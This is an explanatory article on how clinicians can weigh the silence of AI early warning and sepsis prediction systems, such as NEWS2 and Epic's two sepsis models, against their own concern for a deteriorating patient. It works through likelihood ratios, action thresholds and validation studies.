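# Clinical judgement when an AI warning system fails to flag a deteriorating patient

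## What a silent warning system tells a clinician

A nurse thinks a patient looks worse than an hour ago, but the ward's early warning system shows no alert. An early warning system is a score or computer model that uses recorded data to estimate a patient's risk of deterioration, a worsening that may lead to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. It alerts staff when the estimate rises above a set level. The National Health Service in England has adopted one such system for adult patients. Epic, whose electronic records covered 48% of American acute-care beds in 2022, supplies other such systems as part of its software. These systems are mainly used to prompt staff who have not noticed a problem, but this nurse has already noticed one and has to decide how much the lack of an alert should count against that judgement.

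Most ward patients never deteriorate. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, followed 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the north-eastern United States, and 4.6% of them included a death on the ward or a transfer from the ward to intensive care. A common cause of deterioration is sepsis, in which the body's response to a severe infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, and patients who get fluids and antibiotics early die less often. To respond quickly when a ward patient deteriorates, many hospitals keep a rapid response team of critical care staff, who can be called because of an alert or a nurse's concern.

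### From vital signs to an alert

The simplest systems add up points. In NEWS2, described in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), staff measure breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Each measurement scores 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. Suppose the nurse's patient breathes 22 times a minute, with a pulse of 105, a temperature of 38.3 °C and nothing else out of range. On the college's chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), the breathing rate scores 2 and the pulse and temperature score 1 each, for a total of 4.

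A total of 5 calls for an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor or an acute-team nurse, and a total of 7 calls for emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. At 4, the college says a registered nurse should assess the patient and decide whether to escalate, so in this case the decision returns to the person who raised the concern.

The total is also less objective than it looks. New confusion adds 3 points, and the Royal College of Physicians warns that it may be subtle and tells staff to assume confusion is new when they can't be sure. If the nurse is uneasy partly because the patient seems slightly muddled, recording new confusion raises the score from 4 to 7. If the nurse records "alert" instead, the score stays at 4 and no warning appears.

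*Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration* (Muralitharan, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) describes two limits of points-based scores: they ignore trends, and they score each vital sign separately, although a fast pulse can mean something different in a patient with a fever. A breathing rate can climb from 12 to 20 over an afternoon without earning any points. Machine-learning scores learn such patterns from past patients' records. eCART, one of the six scores that Edelson and colleagues compared, uses dozens of extra inputs. Two of its most influential inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic pressure of the previous 24 hours. Epic's Deterioration Index produces a new score every 15 minutes, but *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes that Epic has not made the index's structure or training public. A nurse cannot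 recalculate its score by hand, as they can with a NEWS2 total.

With either kind of score, someone, usually the hospital, has to choose the alert threshold, the score at which the system notifies staff. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that a hospital in Wigan, England, built for itself and used with a very high threshold. In three months of live use with 2,625 patients, the model's red alerts were right 60% of the time but caught only 14% of deteriorations. A NEWS2 total of 7 or more caught 38% and was right 16% of the time. A lower threshold on the same model would have roughly matched NEWS2, but the team rejected it because it meant many more alerts. They were concerned about alert fatigue, in which staff respond less and less to alerts after many that needed no action. The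 choice is defensible, since they meant the red alert to supplement NEWS2, not replace it. But it means that a worried nurse can infer almost nothing from the absence of a red alert.

### A thousand patients

Four standard measures describe how often a system is right. For example, a system with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% might monitor 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will deteriorate.

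| | Deteriorate | Stay stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Silence | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the system flags, here 30 of 50. The other 20 are false negatives, or misses. Specificity is the share of stable patients whom the system does not flag, here 855 of 950. The other 95 get a needless alert. The remaining two measures group patients by whether the system flagged them. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, here 30 of 125, or 24%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not deteriorate, here 855 of 875, or 97.7%.

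The negative predictive value is less reassuring than it sounds, because it mostly reflects how rare deterioration is. Since 95% of these patients were going to stay stable anyway, a screen that was switched off would have a negative predictive value of 95%. A buyer who looked only at this measure also could not tell the best score from the worst. At the higher of the two thresholds that Edelson and colleagues tested, all six scores had negative predictive values between 99.1% and 99.4% for a single reading, while their sensitivities ranged from 24% to 43%.

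A model can have a high negative predictive value and still miss most cases. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested Epic's newer sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays and split the results by age. Among patients under 34, the model missed about 65% of sepsis cases and had a negative predictive value of 99.5%. Among those over 69, it missed about 33% and had a value of 96.5%. The absence of an alert looked most reliable in the group where the model missed the largest share of cases, because few young patients develop sepsis.

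So 97.7% is true of a patient picked at random from the 875 quiet ones. The nurse did not pick this patient at random.

### What silence does to a 30% worry

The number that carries over to a patient who already worries somebody is the likelihood ratio of silence, the factor by which silence multiplies the odds of deterioration. It comes from Bayes' rule in its odds form. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and new evidence multiplies them by a ratio: how often the evidence turns up when the event is coming, over how often it turns up when it isn't. Silence turns up in 40% of patients who deteriorate (1 − sensitivity) and in 90% of those who do not (specificity). Hence:

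likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44

If a clinician puts the risk at 30% before looking at the screen, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 0.44, the likelihood ratio for silence, gives odds of 0.19, or a probability of 16%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients at 30% risk, 300 will deteriorate and 700 will not. The system is silent about 120 of the 300 and 630 of the 700, so 120 of the 750 patients it doesn't flag, or 16%, will deteriorate.

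The lack of an alert roughly halves the patient's estimated risk, but that risk is still more than three times the average ward patient's before anyone checks a screen. The 40% and 90% are also plausible. Tuttle and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, which would give a ratio of 0.43. They warn, though, that the two figures cover different periods (the eight hours before onset for septic patients, the whole stay for everyone else), so a ratio calculated from them is rough.

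The ratio of silence depends heavily on the period it covers. Over a whole stay, it is 0.26 for eCART, 0.37 for the original NEWS and 0.51 for Epic's Deterioration Index, each at its high-risk threshold. These ratios are calculated from counts published by Edelson and colleagues, some of whom are affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind eCART. For single readings, the ratios run from 0.58 for eCART to 0.77 for Epic's index. A whole-stay count treats an event as caught if an alert fires at any time before it, even minutes before, and the median warning for Epic's index at that threshold was one hour. A nurse at the bedside can't know whether an alert will come later, so the single-reading figures are closer to the nurse's situation.

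| Clinician's estimate before looking | Ratio 0.26 (eCART, whole stay) | Ratio 0.44 (worked example) | Ratio 0.77 (Epic's index, one reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 30% | 10% | 16% | 25% |
| 50% | 21% | 31% | 44% |

Single-reading figures have their own flaw, as Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) point out in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*. Once a live alert fires, staff act on it, and what happens to the patient afterwards may differ from what old records would suggest. Neither column of real figures is reliable to the second digit.

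The negative likelihood ratio is the miss rate divided by the specificity. Specificity cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio cannot be lower than the miss rate. In Wigan, red alerts missed 86% of deteriorations, so if a clinician put a patient's risk of deterioration at 30%, the absence of a red alert could lower that estimate to 27% at best.

### Whether 16% is enough to act on

A risk of 16% is high or low only in relation to what the clinician might do about it. Pauker and Kassirer gave medicine a rule for this in 1975, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it. Call B the net benefit of acting: how much better off a patient who has the problem is with the action than without it. Call H the net harm: how much worse off a patient without the problem is for having gone through it. At probability p, acting is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1 −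 p) × H, and rearranging gives the action threshold:

act when p is greater than H / (H + B)

A bedside review by a doctor, with a fresh set of vital signs, takes some staff time and may disturb the patient's sleep. If the benefit of catching a real deterioration is 19 times the harm of an unnecessary review, the threshold for review is 1/20, or 5%. A transfer to intensive care takes up a scarce bed and puts a stable patient through a lot for no benefit. If its benefit to a deteriorating patient is only three times that harm, the threshold for transfer is 1/4, or 25%. Both ratios are invented for illustration. At a 30% probability of deterioration, the clinician should do both. At 16%, the review is still clearly justified but the transfer is not, so the system's silence should change only the decision about transfer. More generally, a 16% probability justifies any step whose benefit is more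 than about five times its harm.

Doctors already require different levels of certainty for different treatments. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when it is not very probable, whereas they want near-certainty before starting chemotherapy.

A hospital's choice of alerts also indicates how much risk it thinks warrants a response. The Advance Alert Monitor, which scores inpatients every hour, alerts when the predicted risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours passes 5%, according to Schuler and colleagues. In the study by Edelson and colleagues, when Epic's index crossed its high-risk threshold, the patient deteriorated within 24 hours 14.5% of the time. A patient whose risk is 16% after the system has stayed silent is about as likely to deteriorate as a patient with that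 Epic alert. A hospital that sends someone to the patient with the alert has no obvious reason not to send someone to the patient without one, provided the clinician's 30% estimate is accurate and covers a similar period.

Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the classic formula assumes that having the disease and suffering its outcome are separate things. Researchers define deterioration by its outcomes, so using the same outcome to set both the probability and the benefit counts it twice. For such cases they compare the risk with a different threshold, which is the harm of the step divided by the proportion of bad outcomes it prevents. A review that does 1/200 as much harm as a bad outcome, and prevents one bad outcome in ten, again has a threshold of 5%. If it prevents only one in a hundred, the threshold rises to 50%. The case for a low-harm step therefore depends on whether the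 person who responds can do something useful, and Schuler and colleagues note that the patients at highest risk are not always the ones whom treatment can still help.

### When worry and score share their evidence

All of this used a sensitivity and specificity measured on every patient in the hospital. The nurse needs the figures for patients who already worry a nurse:

(share of worrying patients who deteriorate and get no alert) / (share of worrying patients who stay stable and get no alert)

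with each share taken within its own group. The two ratios are equal only if, among patients with the same eventual outcome, worry and alerts occur independently. Statisticians who study tests done in sequence know the problem well. When two tests depend on each other, the second one's sensitivity and specificity change with the result of the first, as *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, and here the first test is the clinician's impression. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* adds that studies of each test in isolation make the combined figures hard to estimate, so analysts often just assume independence, which the review calls a strong assumption. Validation studies of early warning systems rarely record who was worried. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the scores find deterioration that clinicians had missed.

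The error could go either way. If the patients who look ill to a nurse also have the worst vital signs, sensitivity among worrying patients might rise to 75% while specificity drops to 70%. The ratio would then be 0.36, and a 30% risk would fall to 13%. If nurses instead pick up the kind of decline that reaches the chart late, sensitivity among those patients might be 40% with specificity still at 90%. The ratio would then be 0.67, and a 30% risk would fall only to 22%. These numbers are invented, but real ratios do vary in selected groups. *Prognostic Accuracy of Early Warning Scores for Clinical Deterioration*, a study of patients with COVID-19, put the ratio for the original NEWS between 0.43 and 0.57, depending on the threshold. For NEWS2 below 5 it was 1.1, so a score in that range gave no reassurance about the patient's breathing. NEWS2 flagged about three-quarters of both the patients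 who stayed stable and those who got worse. Its overall performance was not distinguishable from guessing in this study, so the exact figure of 1.1 means little.

The source of the worry matters most. Suppose the nurse took the vital signs, saw the 22 breaths a minute and the fever, and arrived at 30% partly because of them. The system adds up the same readings and gets 4. The nurse already knew those readings, so for this nurse the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the risk should stay at 30%. Lowering it to 16% would count the readings twice. The exception is a model that weighs the data better than a person can. Epic's newer sepsis model uses 66 inputs, and its silence may reflect a blood result that the nurse has not seen or has misjudged.

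When the worry comes from grey skin, or from a daughter who says her father is not himself, and nobody has entered either into the record, the system's silence is still informative. The normal vital signs are separate evidence from what the nurse saw, so they ought to lower the estimate by something like the full 0.44. However, a system built on vital signs tends to miss an illness that shows in the skin before it shows in the pulse. A nurse who suspects such an illness has a much better reason to discount the silence than one who simply feels that computers don't understand patients.

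In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) express this mathematically. A system's value to a decision-maker is the value of the person's and the system's information together minus the value of the person's information alone, and it shrinks as the two draw on more of the same evidence. The paper then models people who treat the system's output as independent of their own information when it is not. Such people still gain from the system when the overlap is small. When the overlap is large, they always do worse with the system than the better of the two alternatives, the person alone or the system alone. This result is theoretical and assumes the mistake, but there is experimental evidence that people make it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which professional radiologists did no better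 on average with AI predictions than without. The radiologists neglected the overlap between their own information and the AI's, and also gave the AI too little weight.

Clinicians can also trust a silent system too much. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, and researchers call it an omission error when a clinician fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. The Royal College of Physicians guards against that error with a rule that concern about a patient always overrides the score if the clinician thinks it necessary to escalate.

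### Why the system may be silent

The likelihood ratio averages over every cause of a missing alert. A clinician at the bedside can often find out which cause applies, and the causes differ so much that a minute spent checking may be more useful than the calculation.

When a clinician is worried about a patient and the system gives no alert, the most common explanation is that the patient is stable. In the worked example, this is true of 630 of the 750 such patients. A clinician who always assumes the system has missed something will therefore be wrong about five times out of six. That error rate is tolerable if the clinician responds with a bedside review, but not if they transfer the patient.

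A score that triggers no alert can also be just below the threshold. A patient with a NEWS2 of 4 is one point from an urgent review, but triggers no more of an alert than a patient with a 0. If the screen shows the score and its recent trend, the nurse can see how close the patient is to the threshold and whether the score is rising.

When a warning system is silent, it may be because it has already flagged the patient. To spare staff, many hospitals mute further alerts on a patient for some hours after one has fired. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute on Epic's newer sepsis model and measured the effect by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient who deteriorates above a random one who does not, where 0.5 is equal to guessing. When each prediction was judged separately, the mute lowered AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. They explain that patients who develop sepsis often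 set off a false alarm early in their stay, and the mute then covers the hours when a true alert would have fired. A nurse who starts a shift after the first alert might never know about it.

A warning system may not be designed for a particular patient or condition. NEWS2 is not intended for children under 16 or pregnant women, because their bodies respond differently to acute illness. It can also be unreliable after a spinal cord injury, which disturbs the nerves that control pulse, temperature and blood pressure. A sepsis model is designed to detect only sepsis, so the absence of an alert is not evidence against internal bleeding.

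Missing data are the hardest cause to spot, because a score based on old or absent readings looks like any other. The Wigan model carries the last reading forward until a new one arrives. English guidance sets a minimum of one set of observations every 12 hours for a patient whose NEWS2 is 0, so a reassuring score may rest on readings almost 12 hours old. For blood tests that staff seldom order, Joshi and colleagues filled the gaps with normal values, reasoning that nobody had thought the test necessary. The score can therefore stay low because no one has acted on a suspicion and ordered the test. One of these tests, a marker of strain on the heart, was absent in 92% of cases, although removing it made no material difference to the model's performance.

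That dependence on staff goes beyond one hospital. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* found that models trained only on data that clinicians had initiated, such as their orders, performed nearly as well as models trained on much fuller records, and concluded that current models may mostly extrapolate from the clinician's own thinking. Kamran and colleagues found that Epic's first sepsis model did no better than guessing on predictions made before clinicians had ordered any test or treatment for sepsis. Its successor does much better, with *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reporting only a small drop in performance on such predictions. With a system like the first model, a nurse who waits for an alert before asking for a blood culture may not get the alert until someone orders the culture.

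## The first Epic Sepsis Model: two-thirds of cases missed

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and within three years hundreds of American hospitals were using it. The model is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each item from a patient's record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty applies only during training, when it keeps the weights small so that the model does not fit chance patterns in the data.

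Epic released a successor in 2022, but many hospitals have not switched. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that, by Epic's count, 95 organizations used the new model in August 2025 and more than 100 still used the old one. When a nurse in a hospital using the old model sees no sepsis alert, that result comes from a model that outside researchers have criticised since 2021.

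### The Michigan test

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test of the model. They examined 38,455 adult stays at their medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. The alert threshold was a score of 6, near the bottom of Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

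At that threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases (67%) and raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Its sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* in Fierce Healthcare. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. Some news reports took this to mean the model was "right 63% of the time", which is not what AUROC measures.

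About 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight of them to find one case. Anand Habib, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the study, described a patient whose lung disease caused breathlessness and a fast pulse. The software prompted staff two or three times a day to consider whether this patient was septic.

By the formula in the previous section, the likelihood ratio for no alert is 0.67 divided by 0.83, or 0.81. A clinician who puts the risk of sepsis at 30% and then sees no alert should lower it to about 26%. That is still above the 25% threshold for a transfer to intensive care in the earlier example, so the lack of an alert would not change even that decision. The negative predictive value was 95%, only slightly higher than the 93% of stays that involved no sepsis.

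### The patients whom clinicians had missed

A model that catches only a third of sepsis cases could still be worth having if those are the cases clinicians overlook. To check, the Michigan team looked at when patients received antibiotics, counting treatment as timely if it began no later than three hours after the onset of sepsis. They found that the model flagged 183 patients who did not get timely antibiotics.

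Those 183 are 7% of all the patients with sepsis. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) describes the figure as 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed, but the model's share of those patients was higher. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that 60% of the 1,709 patients without an alert got timely antibiotics. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

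| Patients with sepsis | Timely antibiotics | Late or no antibiotics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| No alert | about 1,025 | about 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,685 | about 867 | 2,552 |

So the model flagged about 39% of the patients whom clinicians treated on time, for whom an alert had less to add, and only about 21% of those whose treatment was late or never came.

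One reason is probably that obvious cases of sepsis are easy for both doctors and software to detect. Late antibiotics are also only a rough sign that clinicians missed sepsis, since a doctor can recognise it and still be slow to treat it. But the same pattern would also appear if scores rose because treatment had already started. Kamran and colleagues note that in the earlier Michigan work, scores often crossed the alert threshold only after a patient had received antibiotics or had a lactate test, which measures an acid that builds up in the blood when the body is under severe strain.

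### Epic's reply

Epic objected to the choice of threshold. In a statement reported by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the Michigan configuration hypothetical. It said that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses better. It also said the model would likely have kept the 183 patients from being overlooked.

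Kamran and colleagues report that a Michigan committee chose 6 for the hospital's own alerts, so the threshold was not very hypothetical. The objection also addresses only false alarms. A higher threshold would have produced fewer of them, but the model would have missed more than the 1,709 cases it did miss, and a missing alert would have been even weaker evidence that a patient did not have sepsis. Epic accepts that trade-off in the same statement. If a hospital follows Epic's advice and gives its nurses the higher threshold, those nurses have more reason to disregard a missing alert than the Michigan figures suggest. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold.

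Epic has a better case on the definition of sepsis. It trained the model on billing codes, counting patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that sepsis has no single accepted definition, and that Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition it later adopted, did not exist when it developed the first model. Singh partly agreed, saying in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes are an imprecise definition and not the one that matters to patients.

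Other tests also suggest that the old model's measured performance depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, mention a study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. Performance also varies by hospital. Under Sepsis-3, the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems in the 2026 multicenter validation. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse performance at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. The ratio of 0.81 therefore applies to one hospital, one threshold and one definition, and the absence of an alert may be more informative elsewhere.

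Some evidence also suggests that the old model's alerts help. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) describes a study in which septic patients got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital when their doctors received the alerts. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44%, although they think it had a high potential for bias, partly because it relied on billing codes. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. These results don't help much in interpreting the absence of an alert, which may give doctors almost no information about a patient even if alerts help the patients who get them.

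### How a score comes to follow the clinician

Epic's definition of sepsis also helps to explain how the model could repeat what clinicians already suspected. Fitting a model gives weight to whatever separates past patients who had the outcome from those who did not, whether that is a sign of illness or a sign that a doctor suspected illness. Fever separates the two groups to some extent, but an antibiotic order may separate them better, because the doctor who wrote it had already considered the fever, the blood results, the patient's colour and what the family said. Epic's first model included antibiotics among its inputs. Its training also placed the onset of sepsis at the time clinicians acted, so in Singh's account Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

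In a hypothetical case, a nurse notices at two o'clock in the afternoon that a patient looks grey and is slow to answer. The vital signs have barely changed, nobody has ordered tests or treatment, and the sepsis score is 3. The nurse calls a doctor, who arrives at half past two and orders a lactate test, blood cultures to check for bacteria, and an antibiotic.

The orders go into the record. The model recalculates every 15 or 20 minutes, and at 2:45 a new input with a large weight raises the score to 7 and triggers an alert. At 4:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who later compares the two times will credit the model with 75 minutes' warning, although the nurse was worried 45 minutes before the alert.

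*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from data leakage, the mistake of testing a model on information that did not yet exist at the time of the prediction. In the invented case, the antibiotic order was in the record at quarter to three, so the model could legitimately use it, and the prediction was correct. A check for leakage would find nothing wrong. But the order was not in the record at two o'clock, when the nurse was deciding whether to call anyone.

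### The score before anyone has acted

Kamran and colleagues measured how well the old model worked at that earlier stage. They evaluated its scores from 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis, and applied three cut-off times to the same scores. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture, which they used as a stand-in for when a clinician recognised possible sepsis.

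| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients in the study. At that stage, neither an alert nor the absence of one was informative. A rough calculation from these figures gives a likelihood ratio of about 1, so a nurse who estimated the risk at 30% would have no reason to change that estimate.

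An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* that the model was meant to find harder-to-recognise patients, and that it had identified some of them up to four hours before clinicians did. That may be true of some patients, but in 85% of the septic stays that Kamran and colleagues studied, clinicians had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. The first order was most often a lactate test.

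When the researchers removed only the scores after a blood culture order, AUROC fell to 0.53, but it stayed at 0.61 when they removed only those after an order for fluids. Clinicians may order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so that order reflects much of their judgement. Fewer than a third of the septic patients had an order for fluids, so using that order as the cut-off removed far fewer scores.

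The model's dependence on clinicians' suspicion explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. The model also has less data early in a stay. The median record held 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that drop of 0.09 comes from predicting early, dependence on clinicians accounts for only about 0.06 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop. The split is crude, since the two models differ in other ways, but it suggests that this dependence is the smaller cause.

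The method may also have slightly understated the model's performance, because it used the highest score from each stay. A patient with neither sepsis nor any of the four orders could reach a high score at any time before discharge, and patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. Septic patients met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, usually with an order even earlier, so their scores had much less time to peak. This could be why the AUROC was slightly below 0.5, and it also affects the estimated likelihood ratio of 1 for no alert. Even with a correction, no alert would still be weak evidence against sepsis, because the model missed 80% of cases at this stage, which makes the ratio at least 0.80 whatever the specificity.

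### The same pattern outside sepsis

Yang and colleagues argue that any model trained on hospital records may have this weakness. Their largest piece of evidence is *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, the study mentioned earlier in which models trained on clinicians' actions nearly matched models with much fuller records. It covered about 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals. The models used demographics, details of the admission and the first day's charges, such as those for a chest X-ray, two blood tests for heart damage and a dose of aspirin. The charges showed which tests were done but not their results, and the models had no vital signs or clinical notes.

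These models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for published models that used full records. The AUROCs were 0.82 and 0.86 for a long stay, and 0.71 and 0.77 for readmission within 30 days.

The same paper also cites a finding about white blood cell counts, which doctors use to look for infection. Patients with an abnormal count were more likely to be alive three years later than patients with a normal count taken at an unusual hour. A blood test in the middle of the night often means that somebody was worried about the patient, and the timing of the test predicted survival better than its result did.

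The comparison with full records is loose, because the published models came from two hospitals and a different set of patients. None of the three outcomes is sepsis or a patient getting worse in the next few hours. A list of charges also reflects how ill a patient is, not only what a doctor thought. The study makes it plausible that a model could do well mainly by following clinicians, but it can't establish that a particular model does. Yang and colleagues, whose paper presents an argument and no new data, accept this. They want developers to test each model on predictions made before a stated sign that clinicians had recognised the problem, such as the first relevant order, and to repeat the test with other signs.

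They also warn that removing orders from the inputs may not be enough. A worried nurse takes vital signs more often, and a model can learn from how often the readings arrive as well as from their values. A hospital where staff order few tests, or are slow to suspect a problem, will generate fewer of these clues, so the model may perform worst where warnings are most needed.

### Being the first to worry

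A patient's score from the old Epic model may be low only because nobody has ordered a blood culture, a lactate test or an antibiotic. A nurse or doctor should check for these orders before giving a low score any weight.

The danger is greatest when two people rely on the score in turn. A nurse who is worried about a patient phones a doctor at night. The doctor asks for the sepsis score, hears that it is low, and decides to wait before ordering cultures. The score stays low, partly because the doctor has ordered nothing that would raise it, so at the next call waiting seems to have been sensible. Neither has been obviously careless, but they have treated the doctor's inaction as evidence about the patient.

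Once the orders are in, a clinician can make the opposite mistake and treat a rising score as a second opinion. If the score rises 15 minutes after a doctor prescribes antibiotics, the rise may only reflect the doctor's own suspicion, because the prescription can raise the score. The study of 42.9 million stays describes a similar problem, in which a test comes back normal and the clinician rules out the disease, but the model still gives a high risk because someone ordered the test. A score that stays low after a full set of tests should carry somewhat more weight than a low score from before anyone acted, but by then the clinician has the test results, which are better evidence.

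These findings don't show that the first person to worry is right. Clinicians placed an early order in 85% of septic stays, but Kamran and colleagues do not report how often they ordered the same tests for patients who never became septic. A clinician who ordered cultures for everybody would appear just as good at anticipating sepsis. Their study is a reason to give little or no weight to the absence of an alert from the old model, which leaves the clinician's estimate unchanged, whether or not it was accurate.

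The argument is also weaker against models that depend less on clinicians' orders. NEWS2 uses no orders, although staff still have to take the readings. Epic's second model performs much better than the first before clinicians act, though Dutta and colleagues found that its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. A nurse can't tell from a missing alert which version the hospital runs. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the old model's full formula and inputs are available to administrators at each hospital, so an administrator can find out which orders raise the score.

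## The second Epic Sepsis Model: better accuracy, but many alerts

Epic's second sepsis model replaces the first model's fixed weight for each item in the record with a set of gradient-boosted trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patient that ends in a number. Boosting builds the trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model adds up their numbers. Because the second question in a tree can depend on the answer to the first, the model can treat a fast pulse differently in a patient with a fever. Epic picked the model's 66 inputs from about 900 candidates, according to Tuttle and colleagues.

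Epic also stopped using billing codes to define sepsis and trained the new model on the Sepsis-3 definition. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis when clinicians suspect an infection and the patient's organ function worsens by at least two points on a standard scale. Researchers infer that clinicians suspected an infection from orders for a culture and antibiotics.

Hospitals can now retrain the model on their own past patients. At Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, Dutta and colleagues did this with about 250,000 visits. Epic supplied the structure and the list of inputs, and the hospitals matched each input to their own records. If nobody had recorded how much oxygen a patient was getting, the model assumed the patient was breathing room air, so a missing entry could keep the score down.

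### A miss rate fixed in advance

Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, who had tested the first model at Michigan, evaluated the second with colleagues in Ohio, Oregon and Georgia. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, covers 227,091 emergency and inpatient stays in four health systems, 7,401 of them with sepsis. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests. The new model did better than the old one at every site and every threshold.

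The researchers set the model's threshold at each of the four sites so that it flagged 60% of septic patients before they met the criteria. Fixing the sensitivity at 60% let them compare the sites on everything else. It also meant that the model missed the other 40%, about 2,960 patients. A hospital that used a lower threshold would miss fewer.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
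|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, whole stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Likelihood ratio of silence, whole stay | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Sensitivity, next four hours | 25% | 42% | 44% | 37% |
| Likelihood ratio of silence, next four hours | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
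| What a 30% concern becomes, next four hours | 25% | 21% | 20% | 22% |

The likelihood ratios and the last row are calculations from the published sensitivities and specificities.

At these thresholds, the new model produced roughly three to seven false alerts for every true one, counting each patient once. The old model, set to catch the same 60%, had a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%, so the new model roughly halves the false alerts.

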